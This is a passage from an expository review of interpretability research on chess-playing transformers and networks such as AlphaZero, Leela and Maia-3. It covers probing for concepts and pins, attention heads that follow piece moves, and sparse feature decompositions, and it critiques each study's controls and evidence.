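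McGrath and colleagues trained a probe on layer 10 of AlphaZero's network to predict Stockfish's total evaluation, and it did so fairly well, with R² above 0.75. Its most extreme errors included 12 positions where it favoured White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. They suggest that Stockfish can leave such captures to its search, while AlphaZero's network has to anticipate some of them. The layer's vectors seem to have carried information about the attack even though nobody had trained this probe to find it.

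The study measures only correlation. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that probing can't distinguish the intended concept from another that usually accompanies it. Their baselines rule out linear cues in the input and random mixing as explanations, but they didn't report tests on pairs of positions that differ only in a blocking piece.

### Human concepts in a searchless transformer

In the NeurIPS 2025 paper *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for human concepts in the 270-million-parameter searchless model of Ruoss and colleagues. They took six strategic themes from a suite of 1,500 expert-chosen positions. They also collected 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that makes memorised openings useless by shuffling the back-rank pieces at the start.

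The team used three probes. The first, a "concept vector", is a direction along which positions with the concept score higher than positions without it, again fitted with a penalty on the number of weights. The other two were a standard linear classifier and a small neural network that received the vectors of all tokens. Both columns of the table give results for the concept vector trained on standard chess. Among the probes trained on standard chess, it was the most accurate on both kinds of position.

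| Concept | Relations involved | Standard chess (%) | Chess960 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | None necessarily | 85.7 | 74.6 |
| Advancing the f-, g- and h-pawns | None necessarily | 84.6 | 75.8 |
| Knight outposts | A pawn defends the knight | 83.6 | 72.4 |
| Advancing the a-, b- and c-pawns | None necessarily | 83.3 | 76.5 |
| Open files and diagonals | Clear lines, coverage | 78.3 | 71.3 |
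| Control of the centre | Coverage of central squares | 77.2 | 72.9 |

The knight outpost comes closest to attacks, defences and pins, because it requires a pawn defending the knight as well as a location deep in enemy territory. Open lines depend on blockers, and control of the centre depends on which pieces cover the central squares. But these are strategic themes that experts recognise, and none of the labels records that one particular piece attacks or defends another.

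Lomasov and colleagues tested layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. Accuracy was highest in the early layers, reaching up to 85%, and typically fell to 50–65% by layer 15. They interpret this decline as a drift from human concepts towards "alien" representations, and the lower scores on Chess960 as a sign that the model relies on memorised patterns.

The evidence for this interpretation is weak. The paper reports no baseline from raw occupancy, an untrained model or random labels. Since the early layers are closest to the input, the probe may score highly there by reading the themes from where the pawns and knights stand. Scores would then fall in later layers because occupancy becomes harder to read.

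A probe may also get the label from the chosen move. The model's input includes a move as well as the position, and the concept vector uses the token from which the model produces its output. If the chosen move advances the a-pawn, a probe could recover much of the label "advancing the a-, b- and c-pawns" from the move alone. The themes also had far fewer examples than AlphaZero's yes-or-no concepts, each of which had at least 50,363 training positions.

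Across all three probes and six concepts, accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points on Chess960, a smaller loss than the abstract's figure of 10–20% suggests. The drop could come from the probe as well as the model. A probe trained on standard games may have learned where outposts usually occur in them, which would help less once the back rank is shuffled.

When a concept becomes harder to read from a model's layers, the model may still be using it, as with threats in AlphaZero. The move a network favours can also change from layer to layer. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025) reads a move choice from successive layers of a Leela network. It reports that playing strength rises steadily across layers, but that some correct puzzle solutions appear early and then disappear.

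### Absolute pins

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tests a much more precise relation, the pin, in the same 270-million-parameter model. The model doesn't have to find the legal moves itself, so training would presumably make pins readable only because they affect the chance of winning.

A linear probe detected whether a position contained a pin much better than all three baselines, which were raw occupancy, an untrained model and random labels. This is the clearest evidence so far that a chess transformer makes a relation between pieces easier to read from its activations than from the board. A weighted sum of occupancy can detect one particular pin, but not pins in general, because different pieces can pin along different lines. The trained model must have done some of the computation needed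 to combine these cases.

The baselines leave open which relation the probe detects. A model might represent something broader, such as an enemy bishop, rook or queen on the same line as the king. The paper calls this geometric alignment between king and slider, a slider being a piece that moves any distance along a line. Every absolute pin includes such an alignment, but many alignments are not pins. With a black king on e8 and a white rook on e1, what stands between them decides the matter:

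| Between rook and king | Aligned | Absolute pin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | yes | no | Black is in check |
| Black knight on e5 | yes | yes | The knight can't move |
| Black knight on e5, black pawn on e7 | yes | no | Either piece shields the king |
| White knight on e5 | yes | no | Moving the knight gives check |

To find out whether the model uses the pin direction, the study intervened on it with mean-difference patching. In its simplest form, this method shifts a vector along a direction by the average gap between two groups of positions:

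h → h + δu,  where δ = u · (μ₁ − μ₀)

Here u is the pin direction, scaled to length 1, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average vectors for positions with and without a pin. Adding δu moves the vector to where it would typically be along u if there were a pin, and subtracting δu does the reverse. In the pin study, this patching changed the model's predicted chance of winning. Without further controls, this would look like good evidence that the model uses its representation of pins to evaluate positions.

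The placebo weakens that conclusion. The study repeated the intervention with a shift of the same size along a direction for king–slider alignment, and this changed the predictions more than the pin intervention did. The two directions were nearly at right angles, so the placebo didn't work by also causing a shift along the pin direction. A change in the output therefore doesn't show that pins have a special role.

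A random direction is a weaker control than a direction for a related concept. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.03, and a random direction may have little to do with anything the model computes. Almost any direction related to the state of the game could have a larger effect than a random one. Comparing with a direction for a related concept tests whether the effect is specific to pins.

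*Fork around and find out part 3* describes a similar control that changed the interpretation of a head in Maia-3. Researchers had taken the head for a fork detector because removing it greatly weakened the model's preference for knight moves that fork two pieces. But removing it made almost no difference when they repeated the test on pawn forks. In Othello, too, different directions can have similar effects. *MetaOthello* reports that probe directions from the standard game could edit the internal board for a variant about as well as the variant's own probes, even though the two sets of directions were only moderately similar.

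The placebo result has more than one possible explanation. The model may compute alignment first and use it to find checks, pins and possible discovered checks. Changing alignment would then affect more of the evaluation than changing pins alone. In that case, the model does use relations between pieces, but the pin direction captures only part of them. Alternatively, a shift of the same length may be more extreme along one direction than the other. If alignment normally moved a vector by 2 units and a pin by 6, a shift of 6 would be normal for pins but three times the usual size for alignment. To check this, researchers could also compare shifts scaled to the normal variation along each direction.

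The near right angle between the probe's direction and the alignment direction offers some support for the probe. The two should have been similar if the probe had only learned to detect alignment. A test on pairs of positions that differ only in a blocker would be more conclusive, because adding the pawn on e7 removes the pin but keeps the alignment.

The study's other control concerns what counts as an effect on behaviour. The model sorts its estimated chance of winning into buckets, and a patch can shift the estimate from one bucket to another without changing the choice of move. Suppose the model estimates that three possible moves give White a 62%, 55% and 40% chance of winning. A patch that adds 3 percentage points to each could change all three buckets, but the first move would still be the best. The recommended move changes only if the patch leaves a different move with the highest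 estimate.

When the study scored the available moves separately, the recommended move rarely changed, although the predictions often moved to another bucket. So the pin direction affected the model's assessment far more than its play. This is partly expected, because if one move wins a queen, a pin elsewhere may not matter, and even a perfect patch would not change the choice. A fair comparison would add or remove the pin on the actual board, count how often the model's recommendation changes, and check how closely the patch reproduces those changes. Without this comparison, a low rate of changed moves is weak evidence that the model ignores pins.

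The layer where the probe was most accurate also differed from the layer where patching had the largest effect, both in the 270-million-parameter model and in a 9-million-parameter version. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found a similar mismatch in Othello. Probes could recover the board state from the last few layers almost as well as from any other layer, but edits in the last two layers had no effect on the next move, while edits in middle layers mostly worked.

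A transformer's structure can explain such a mismatch. An edit affects only the computation that follows it, so editing a pin in a late layer may have little effect if the model has already used it, even when a probe can read the pin easily there. An edit in an early layer changes the pin direction but leaves the encoded positions of the rook, knight and king unchanged, so later layers can recompute the pin from them. The layer with the best probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to where the model computes or uses a pin.

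## Attention heads that follow piece moves

### A table of square pairs

Only attention moves information between squares, so a head must normally bring information about a rook on e1 to e5 before the vector for e5 can encode the rook's attack on that square.

In a square-token model, each head's attention weights form a 64 × 64 table, in which the row for e5 lists how much information e5 takes from each square. The table can represent any relation between two squares. In an ideal knight head, only the 336 entries for squares a knight's move apart would be above zero. The square e4 would take an eighth of its information from each of eight squares, while a1, in the corner, would take half from b3 and half from c2. An ideal bishop head would have 560 entries above zero, and an ideal rook head would have 896.

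The table shows which squares a head attends to, but not what information it moves from them, which depends on the value vectors. If e4 attends to f6 with a weight of 0.9 and a knight stands on f6, the head might move to e4 the information that f6 holds a knight, or that this knight has no safe moves. If the value vector for f6 is close to zero, the head moves almost nothing.

Researchers test whether a head matters by removing it and measuring what changes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, describes two ways to remove a head. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, which can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Mean ablation reduces that risk by substituting the head's average output. The chess studies below that remove heads or single weights use zero ablation, so they need controls to show that the damage is specific.

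### Knight, bishop and rook heads in Leela

In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found heads that follow piece moves in a Leela network with 360 heads, 24 in each of 15 layers. They inspected attention weights in randomly chosen positions and picked out heads whose weights closely resembled the legal moves of one type of piece. They counted 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly through the layers. They found at most a handful of queen heads and suspect that the network mainly combines rook and bishop heads for queens. Different heads seemed to handle pawn advances and pawn captures. King heads were hard to study because few of their positions called for a king move.

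The matrix of piece moves in this network's input supplied part of this geometry. For e4, it marks 35 squares, 27 that a queen could reach in one move and 8 that a knight could. But it doesn't distinguish f6, a knight's move away, from e8, a rook's move away, or h7, a bishop's move away. The network had to learn to separate these three patterns and handle them in different heads.

Jenner and colleagues then tested whether these heads affect the choice of move. They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a much smaller network doesn't. In one puzzle, White plays a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White mates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves.

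The landing square of the third move affected the network's choice of first move before any piece had moved there. For activation patching, the researchers made a small change to each position that spoiled the solution. They measured the drop in the log odds of the correct first move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives it. In layer 10, replacing the vector of the third move's landing square with the one from the changed position lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The squares of the first move and of the change itself also mattered, as expected. Among the other 61 squares, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

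If the network anticipates a rook on h4, the rook heads could help it work out what the rook would do there. To test this, Jenner and colleagues set the attention weights from other squares to the third move's landing square to zero, but only in the heads that match the moving piece. In the example, this would remove every weight on h4 in all 29 rook heads except the one from d4, so that the network could still consider the rook move itself. They ran the test on puzzles whose solutions continue after the third move. In 60% of them, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. The same intervention had little effect in heads for other types of piece, or on a random square.

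These controls show that the match between the piece and the head's geometry mattered, so general disruption of the network is unlikely to explain the effect. The result also concerns a piece that has not yet arrived, so the heads do more than encode the attacks already on the board. This does not show what information they move from h4.

### Squares linked by a plan

Another head in the same network, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), links squares that belong to one line of play. Jenner and colleagues replaced each head's output in turn with its output from the changed position. Replacing L12H12's output had by far the largest average effect.

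In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 attention weights was the one from the first move's landing square to the third move's landing square (from g6 to h4 in the example). Setting this weight alone to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

The squares g6 and h4 are a knight's move apart, but the two landing squares are placed differently in other puzzles. They are related because they belong to the same plan, which a fixed table of piece moves can't capture. The vectors do encode this relation. Given the first move's landing square, a bilinear probe on the vectors picked the third move's landing square out of all 64 squares with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

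The link is strongest in sacrifices. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there. In the other 17%, removing the single weight had less effect than removing the other 4,095. Cruz (2025) found a similar difference in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* after sorting the puzzles by which moves share a landing square. When the reply captured on the first landing square and the third move went elsewhere, copying in L12H12's output from the changed position lowered the log odds by 0.73, more than for any other head. When the three moves landed on three different squares, replacing any single head's output had little effect, perhaps because several heads contribute in such puzzles.

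*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeats the tests on 8,648 puzzles where Leela's middle layers favour the correct move but the final output doesn't. Removing the weight between the two landing squares had a similar but smaller effect on these puzzles, so L12H12 can pass on relevant information about a line that the network doesn't end up playing.

### What GAB and the dot product contribute

Jenner and colleagues studied each head's combined weights without examining where they came from. Monroe and colleagues separated the attention score in Maia-3 into its two parts, the bias from GAB and the dot product of query and key, each of which gives its own 64 × 64 table. They computed these tables for 30,000 positions from Lichess blitz games and compared rows from the same head in two ways. They compared the rows for one square, such as c1, in two different positions, and the rows for two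 squares, such as c1 and f6, in the same position.

| Average correlation between rows | GAB | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
| Same square, different positions | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| Different squares, same position | 0.005 | 0.816 |

The earlier example of a white rook on c1 and a pinned black knight on c5 illustrates these numbers. If that head behaves like the average one, its GAB row for c1, which marks the squares a rook's move away, will look much the same in another game. Its GAB row for f6 will be quite different from the c1 row, because other squares are a rook's move from f6. The dot-product rows for c1 and f6 will both mark mostly the same important pieces, but those pieces will stand on other squares in another game.

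The correlations alone don't show that GAB follows piece moves. An ideal rook table would have 1 for every pair of squares a rook's move apart and 0 elsewhere. Its correlation between positions would be 1, because it never changes, and the average correlation between its rows for different squares would be −0.016. GAB's correlations are similar, but so are those of a table of random numbers that stays the same in every position. The evidence for rook and knight patterns comes from looking at the tables of individual heads.

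We also can't tell from the figure of 0.770 whether GAB responds to blockers. Suppose that a pawn on c3 changed the entries for c4 through c8 in the c1 row of the ideal rook table from 1 to 0. The new row would have a correlation of 0.76 with the old one. A head that tracked blockers perfectly could therefore be about as consistent as the average GAB table. Monroe and colleagues attribute the variation mainly to general features such as the stage of the game, but the correlations don't separate the effects of those features from the effects of blockers.

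In L14H11, a head in the last layer of the 191-million-parameter Leela network, the bias covers a wide range of piece moves early in the game and concentrates on king moves late in the game. This matches how chess is played, since kings usually stay sheltered until most of the pieces are gone and then become active. Because the head's learned geometry changes during the game, labelling it a king head from endgames alone would misdescribe what it does earlier.

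The high figure of 0.816 for the dot product suggests that, on average, it marks roughly the same target squares for every square, which leaves most of the pairing to GAB. Its rows would differ more if it mainly picked out targets that suit the piece on each square. But correlations ignore the size of the numbers, so they can't show which part has more influence on the final weights. Monroe and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, and they didn't remove either part to measure its effect.

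### A knight head in Maia-3

David Litman studied one head that follows knight moves in more detail in a series of informal blog posts. He used the smallest version of Maia-3, which has 5 million parameters and eight layers of eight heads, numbered from 0, and set it to imitate very strong players. For *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork*, he collected 500 knight moves that attack the king and queen at once. He applied the model's final scoring step to the vectors at each stage, as if the model ended there. The fork's score most often rose past his threshold just after the attention step of layer 5.

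In Litman's example, a black knight on e4 can move to f2 and attack a queen on d3 and a king on h1. In head L5H5, the knight's square puts 23.8% of its attention on f2, compared with 1.6% if its attention were spread evenly. From f2 to the queen's and king's squares, GAB adds 3.05 and 3.39 to the attention scores, while the dot product adds only 0.62 and 1.45. Litman concludes that geometry dominates here. But the softmax depends only on differences between scores in the same row, so we would also need both parts' scores for the other squares to confirm this.

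*One attention head carries knight forks*, an informal software demonstration by Litman, cites a larger test in which removing the head lowered the fork's score by 2.78. Removing any other head in the layer lowered it by at most 0.14. Litman warns that the demonstration's own sample is tiny. In *Fork around and find out part 2*, he gives the drop from removing the head as 2.94 and adds that the fork was no longer the model's first choice in 62 of 100 positions.

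The second post also asks whether the model treats a fork as one pattern or as two separate attacks. Litman edited the positions to remove the queen, move the king away, or both, and compared the scores S of the same knight move:

I = S(fork) − S(check only) − S(queen attack only) + S(neither)

If each threat adds a fixed amount to the score, I is zero. With invented scores of 7, 5, 3 and 1, I = 7 − 5 − 3 + 1 = 0. In Maia-3, I stayed near zero through most layers and rose to about 1.5 near the end. A fork's score is thus roughly the sum of its two threats, as we would expect if the model computed the attacks on the king and queen separately. But the late rise is not trivial, since it is about half the effect of removing L5H5. The method would also miss any representation of forks that doesn't show up directly in the move's score.

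Removing L5H5 made almost no difference to pawn forks (their score changed by +0.10), which led Litman to withdraw the idea of a fork head. In *Fork around and find out part 3*, he then measured the head's effect on other kinds of knight move. In the table, a negative number means the head had been raising the move's score, and a positive number means it had been lowering it.

| Knight move | Change in score without L5H5 |
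|---|---|
| Good move that creates a real threat | −0.67 |
| Good move that attacks nothing new | −0.30 |
| Bad move that creates a real threat | +0.27 |
| Bad move that attacks nothing new | +0.78 |
| Harmless attack on a pawn | −0.11 |
| Harmless attack on a bishop | −0.01 |
| Harmless attack on a rook | +0.13 |
| Harmless attack on a queen | +0.56 |

Litman now describes L5H5 as a head that evaluates knight moves and mainly suppresses pointless ones. Every move in the table has the same geometry, yet the head supports some and suppresses others, a difference that its knight-shaped attention pattern alone could not reveal. Its output seems to reflect whether an attack is a real threat, which depends on the target's value and whether another piece defends it.

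The evidence for the new description also has a weakness, because Litman sorted the moves into good and bad by the model's own ranking. If L5H5 lowers a move's score, that move is more likely to be classed as bad, so the sorting partly produces the result. The division into harmless attacks by target doesn't have this problem. Litman also mentions a GAB pattern that looks just like a bishop's moves but is unrelated to the point at which bishop moves become readable, another case where a head's pattern is a poor guide to its function.

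### Deeper heads at higher skill

Maia-3 takes the players' ratings as input, so a researcher can change the skill it imitates without retraining it. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, a September preprint, removed each of the 128 heads of the 23-million-parameter version in turn at 19 rating settings from 700 to 2500. (This version has 16 heads per layer, so its L5H5 is not the head described above.) For each move, he added up the absolute changes in its score from removing the heads of layer l, which gives a total mₗ, and calculated the average depth:

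average depth = Σₗ l · mₗ / Σₗ mₗ

He collected 500 forks of the king and queen for each type of piece. The table covers the forks that remained the model's first choice at every setting.

| Forking piece | Positions | Increase in average depth from 700 to 2500 (layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 261 | 0.52 |
| Bishop | 243 | 0.55 |
| Knight | 368 | 0.88 |
| Rook | 238 | 0.52 |

The average depth rose at each of the 18 steps for all four pieces. In his first post, Litman had predicted that tactics would instead appear in earlier layers at higher skill. As the rating rose, the model's best alternatives to the fork also depended on deeper heads, by 0.22 to 0.29 layers, even though those moves became less probable. Growing confidence in the fork therefore can't fully explain the shift.

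Average depth can increase even when early heads contribute as much as before. If a head in layer 2 always contributes 0.6 while a head in layer 5 grows from 0.2 to 1.2, the average depth rises from 2.75 to 4. Litman found a similar pattern in Maia-3. Head L2H8 contributed about the same to forks at every rating, while L5H2 and L7H12 contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at 2500 as at 700. At 2500, those two heads accounted for 30% of the total for knight forks.

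The attention patterns of L2H8, L5H2 and L7H12 suggest that the heads have different roles. L2H8 seems to connect squares with valuable pieces that are diagonally close. L5H2 follows knight moves precisely and attends most strongly from a valuable piece's square to a square where a knight would fork that piece and another. L7H12 has a similar but more diffuse pattern. On this reading, the early head finds pieces worth attacking and the later heads apply the knight's move pattern, with more influence at higher skill. But these descriptions rest on attention maps from one randomly generated position. Removing the heads showed that they matter for forks but did not test this explanation of why.

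The preprint also revisits whether forks are represented as more than their two separate threats. In edited positions, the average depth of knight forks rose by 0.86 layers, compared with 0.40 for the check alone and 0.34 for the attack on the queen alone. Litman considers the excess over the sum of the two, 0.74, consistent with a separate representation of forks. This is weaker evidence than his earlier comparison of scores because average depth is a ratio, so the shifts for two threats need not add up to the shift for a fork even if their effects on the score do.

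### Open and blocked lines

Knights jump over other pieces, so a head can follow their attacks exactly without taking account of the squares in between. The best-studied heads in Maia-3 follow knights, so we need to study the heads that follow bishops, rooks and queens to learn how attention handles blockers.

A rook head might give full weight to every square on the rook's rank and file, even those behind other pieces, or it might stop at the first piece in each direction. Jenner and colleagues compared their bishop and rook heads with legal moves, which stop at the first piece, but they judged the similarity by eye and report no test with added blockers. Their changed positions sometimes add or remove a pawn, but they chose these changes for their effect on the best move, not to open or close a line. Litman removed whole heads, which tests their importance but not the route between two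 particular squares. He notes that he hasn't tested the effects of GAB and the dot product separately.

The six-piece position with the rook on e1 and the knight on e5 would give a direct test of whether a rook head tracks clear lines. A researcher could record the weight that e5 gives to e1 in each rook head without an extra pawn, with a white pawn on e4, and with that pawn on f4 instead. If a head tracks clear lines, this weight should fall only when the pawn is on e4. To see whether the change matters, the researcher could then restore the old weight while leaving the pawn on e4, and check whether the network evaluates the knight as if it were under attack.

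If the weight didn't change, the network could still detect the blocked attack. A head that ignores blockers can bring e5 information about both the rook on e1 and the pawn on e4. If the value vectors also encode which squares these pieces occupy, the small network that follows can combine this information to detect that the pawn blocks the rook. The attention table would then reflect only how pieces move on an empty board, while the vector for e5 correctly recorded that no rook attacks it.

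## Sparse features for attack, defence and coverage

### Looking for features before naming them

If the vector for e5 records that no rook attacks the square, a probe will reveal this only if a researcher has thought to label positions by whether a rook attacks e5. The pin study could compare pins with king–slider alignment only because it had labels for both. A network may also divide positions in ways that no chess book does. For instance, it could have one direction for knights attacked by a bishop and another for knights attacked by a pawn, but none for attacked knights in general.

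Sparse methods first break the model's vectors down into a long list of recurring directions, called features, without using any labels. Researchers then look at the positions where a feature is most active and try to describe what those positions have in common.

A network can store more facts than its vectors have entries by giving each fact its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition, and it does little harm as long as only a few of the facts are true at once. But a single entry can then vary with many unrelated facts, so individual entries are usually hard to interpret.

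### Three ways to break a model down

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a vector x from a few directions d₁, …, dₘ on a long learned list:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here W, b and c are learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The number fᵢ is the activation of feature i. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖ + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term penalises a poor copy of x. The second penalises activity, which pushes most activations to zero. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse copy. In the six-piece position, the vector for e5 would ideally split into a sum something like 4 × "black knight" + 3 × "attacked by a rook" + 3 × "defended by a pawn" (the numbers are invented).

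A transcoder applies the same idea to a computation. It imitates a layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron), the small network that processes each token separately. In the version that Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, trained on a Leela network, it takes the MLP's input x and predicts its output y:

z = TopK(W_E x + b_E)

ŷ = W_D z + b_D

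TopK keeps the K largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. An autoencoder's features describe what a vector contains, while a transcoder's features describe what the MLP adds to it. For example, if attention has brought information to e5 about a rook on e1 and a pawn on e4, the MLP may combine the two, and a transcoder could then have a feature for the blocked attack.

Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) does the same for attention. It replaces a layer's heads with thousands of much smaller ones, each of which moves a single number. The activation of one such feature on square i is

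zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ,  where vⱼ = w · xⱼ

The weights Aᵢⱼ come from queries and keys as in an ordinary head, and only the strongest features on each square stay active. Each term Aᵢⱼvⱼ is the contribution of square j. If a feature has an activation of 3.2 on h7 and d3 contributes 3.0 of it, the activation comes mainly from whatever stands on d3. The contribution is near zero when vⱼ is near zero, even if the attention weight Aᵢⱼ is large. A Lorsa feature can therefore identify both squares in a relation, the attacker's and the target's.

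### Board properties in Chess-GPT

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* compares ways of training sparse autoencoders, using chess because a program can label many properties of a board exactly. The researchers trained more than 500 autoencoders, each with 4,096 or 8,192 features, on the 512-entry vectors after the sixth layer of Chess-GPT.

The study scores the features in two ways. The first finds the single feature that best predicts each property and records its F1 score. The paper calls the average of these scores "coverage", a term unrelated to the squares a piece covers. The second collects all features that predict a property with at least 95% precision in 1,000 games, then counts the property as present in 1,000 new games whenever any of these features is active.

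The table shows the best results from any autoencoder. The last column is for a network with random weights.

| Property | Depends on | Linear probe | Best feature | Precise features combined | Best feature, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player has a queen | Occupancy | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Player has both bishops | Occupancy | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Given piece on a given square | Occupancy | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.11 |
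| Player is in check | Attack | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Player can capture the queen | Attack | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| Player has a fork | Attack | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Opponent attacks a given square | Coverage | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Piece pinned to its king | Pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The list also includes legal moves and possible checks, which are relations too, and castling rights, which depend on the history of the game. Elsewhere the paper reports higher scores for pieces on squares, 0.48 for the best single feature and 0.85 for the combination. Single features score poorly on this task because many represent a configuration, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3.

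The perfect score for check is weak evidence that the model represents attacks, since it can pick up the plus sign that Prince objected to. The score for pins may not be much better than that of a feature active in every position. Such a feature would have perfect recall and a precision of p, the share of positions with a pin, so its F1 score would be 2p/(1 + p). If 14% of positions contained a pin, this would be 0.25, the same as the score for random weights. The best pin feature in the trained model reached only 0.33. The linear probe did much better on pins, with 0.67 against 0.00 for random weights, so the vectors carry some information about pins that no single feature isolates. The study takes probe scores below 0.95 as a sign that Chess-GPT doesn't represent these properties linearly, and leaves open whether it represents them at all.

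Yet the study does illustrate a pin feature, which responds to moves that answer a check along a diagonal by creating a pin, wherever this happens and whichever piece is pinned. Another feature responds to a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. Both features respond to relations between pieces, but much narrower ones than "pin" or "attack".

In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) found candidate features for rook threats and for protection in a convolutional Leela network. But he picked them by hand, using the examples that activated each one most, and did not measure how often the labels were right.

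### Features in Leela's BT4

Lin and colleagues trained a transcoder and a Lorsa module for each of BT4's 15 layers. They believe this is the first sparse decomposition of both the MLPs and the attention of a whole transformer. They trained the modules on 800 million square vectors from Lichess games, equivalent to 12.5 million positions, and used another 100 million for analysis. Each module has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on each square. The Lorsa modules kept GAB, so their features can use the same learned geometry as BT4's heads.

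The copies are imperfect. Every module explains more than 60% of the variation in the output it imitates, but the Lorsa modules do worse in the middle layers than elsewhere. The features could therefore miss some of what BT4 computes about relations.

Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, scored features from 1 to 5 on how consistent their activations were and how complex their patterns were. The players did not know which kind of feature they were scoring.

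| Type | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Lorsa features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| Single MLP neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The players rated the Lorsa features without seeing the source squares, which kept the comparison blind but probably lowered the features' scores. The ratings support the case against single entries, but a feature that only detected knights would also be perfectly consistent.

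Lin and colleagues therefore wrote a rule for each of 21 features, specifying the squares where the feature should be active if its label is right. They counted a feature as active on a square if its activation there exceeded 10% of its maximum, and used up to 1,000 activations per feature. Precision is the share of active squares that fit the rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule that are active. The table gives the main relational features, with layers numbered from 0.

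| Label | Module and layer | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy piece that a pawn can capture | Transcoder, 6 | 97.0 | 86.6 |
| Own king's movement | Lorsa, 1 | 100 | 54.9 |
| Own knight's movement | Lorsa, 5 | 100 | 61.3 |
| Own bishop's movement | Lorsa, 7 | 86.3 | 65.8 |
| Own bishop's movement | Lorsa, 8 | 98.7 | 85.8 |
| Enemy rook's coverage along a rank | Lorsa, 0 | 99.3 | 23.8 |
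| Enemy queen's threat of mate | Transcoder, 1 | 67.0 | 10.0 |

If a sample contains 1,000 squares within a bishop's reach, a recall of 65.8% means that the bishop feature in layer 7 is active on 658 of them. These make up 86.3% of all its active squares, so it is active on about 762 squares in total, including about 104 outside the bishop's reach. By the same arithmetic, the queen feature would be active on 100 of 1,000 squares where the queen threatens mate, and on about 49 others.

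Precision also depends on how many squares fit the rule by chance. At most 8 of the 64 squares are next to a given king, so a feature active on random squares would have a precision of no more than 12.5% for the king rule. The scores in the table are well above chance levels like this, even the 67.0% for mate threats, which are rare.

The seven labels vary widely in how hard they are to compute. A Lorsa feature could produce the knight pattern in one step, with an attention bias shaped like a knight's move and a value that is high for the player's own knights. Rook and bishop coverage also depends on blockers, and a threat of mate depends on the king's escape squares and possible defenders as well. Precision and recall are lowest for threats of mate, the hardest of the seven to compute.

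For the king, knight and bishop features, the rules also require the activation to come largely from the piece's square. Otherwise, a feature active around g1 might fit the king rule just by detecting that White has castled.

The 21 features come from a total of 491,520, and Lin and colleagues describe the selection as non-exhaustive. The table therefore shows that BT4 has such features but not how common they are.

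A yes-or-no rule can also miss information in the strength of an activation. One transcoder feature in layer 10 is active when the queens can be exchanged. Over 1,000 activations, its strength correlated (0.52) with whether another piece protected the queen. The feature therefore carries some information about defence, although it is labelled only for the exchange.

### Blockers and a probable misprint

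We can't tell from the bishop features whether BT4 encodes true coverage unless we know how the rule treats blockers, and the appendix doesn't define "bishop-reach". It defines "n-move reachability" as the squares a piece can legally reach within n moves, which would take blockers into account, but the bishop rule doesn't use this term. Another rule, for a feature that marks checks threatened by a rook or queen, allows up to two pieces in the way. That rule has a precision of 98.3%, so at least some lines in BT4's features run through other pieces.

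The layer 8 feature and the bishop rule probably treat blockers the same way, because a mismatch would make 98.7% precision and 85.8% recall hard to reach unless the sample consisted mainly of open positions. Including squares behind a blocker in the rule but not the feature would lower recall, and the reverse would lower precision. Many squares would be affected. At the start of a game, five of the seven squares on the diagonals of the bishop on c1 lie behind its own pawns, and most middlegame bishops are still partly blocked. However, the scores can't show whether the rule and the feature both take blockers into account or both ignore them.

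The rook feature's label refers to an enemy rook's coverage along a rank, but its rule reads "Squares in rank-wise defensive coverage Opp.Knight". Knights don't cover ranks, and Lin and colleagues refer to the rook everywhere else, so "Knight" is probably a misprint. However, the rule might mean enemy knights that a rook defends along a rank.

This would change what their main example shows. Black has a rook on f7, a knight on g7 and a pawn on h7, and the feature is active on g7 but not on h7. Lin and colleagues conclude that the rook's coverage stops at the knight. But a feature for defended knights would also be silent on h7, because a pawn stands there. Three small changes to the position would separate the possibilities:

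| Contents of g7 and h7 | Active squares if the feature marks coverage | Active squares if it marks defended knights |
|---|---|---|
| Knight, pawn (as in the example) | g7 | g7 |
| Pawn, pawn | g7 | none |
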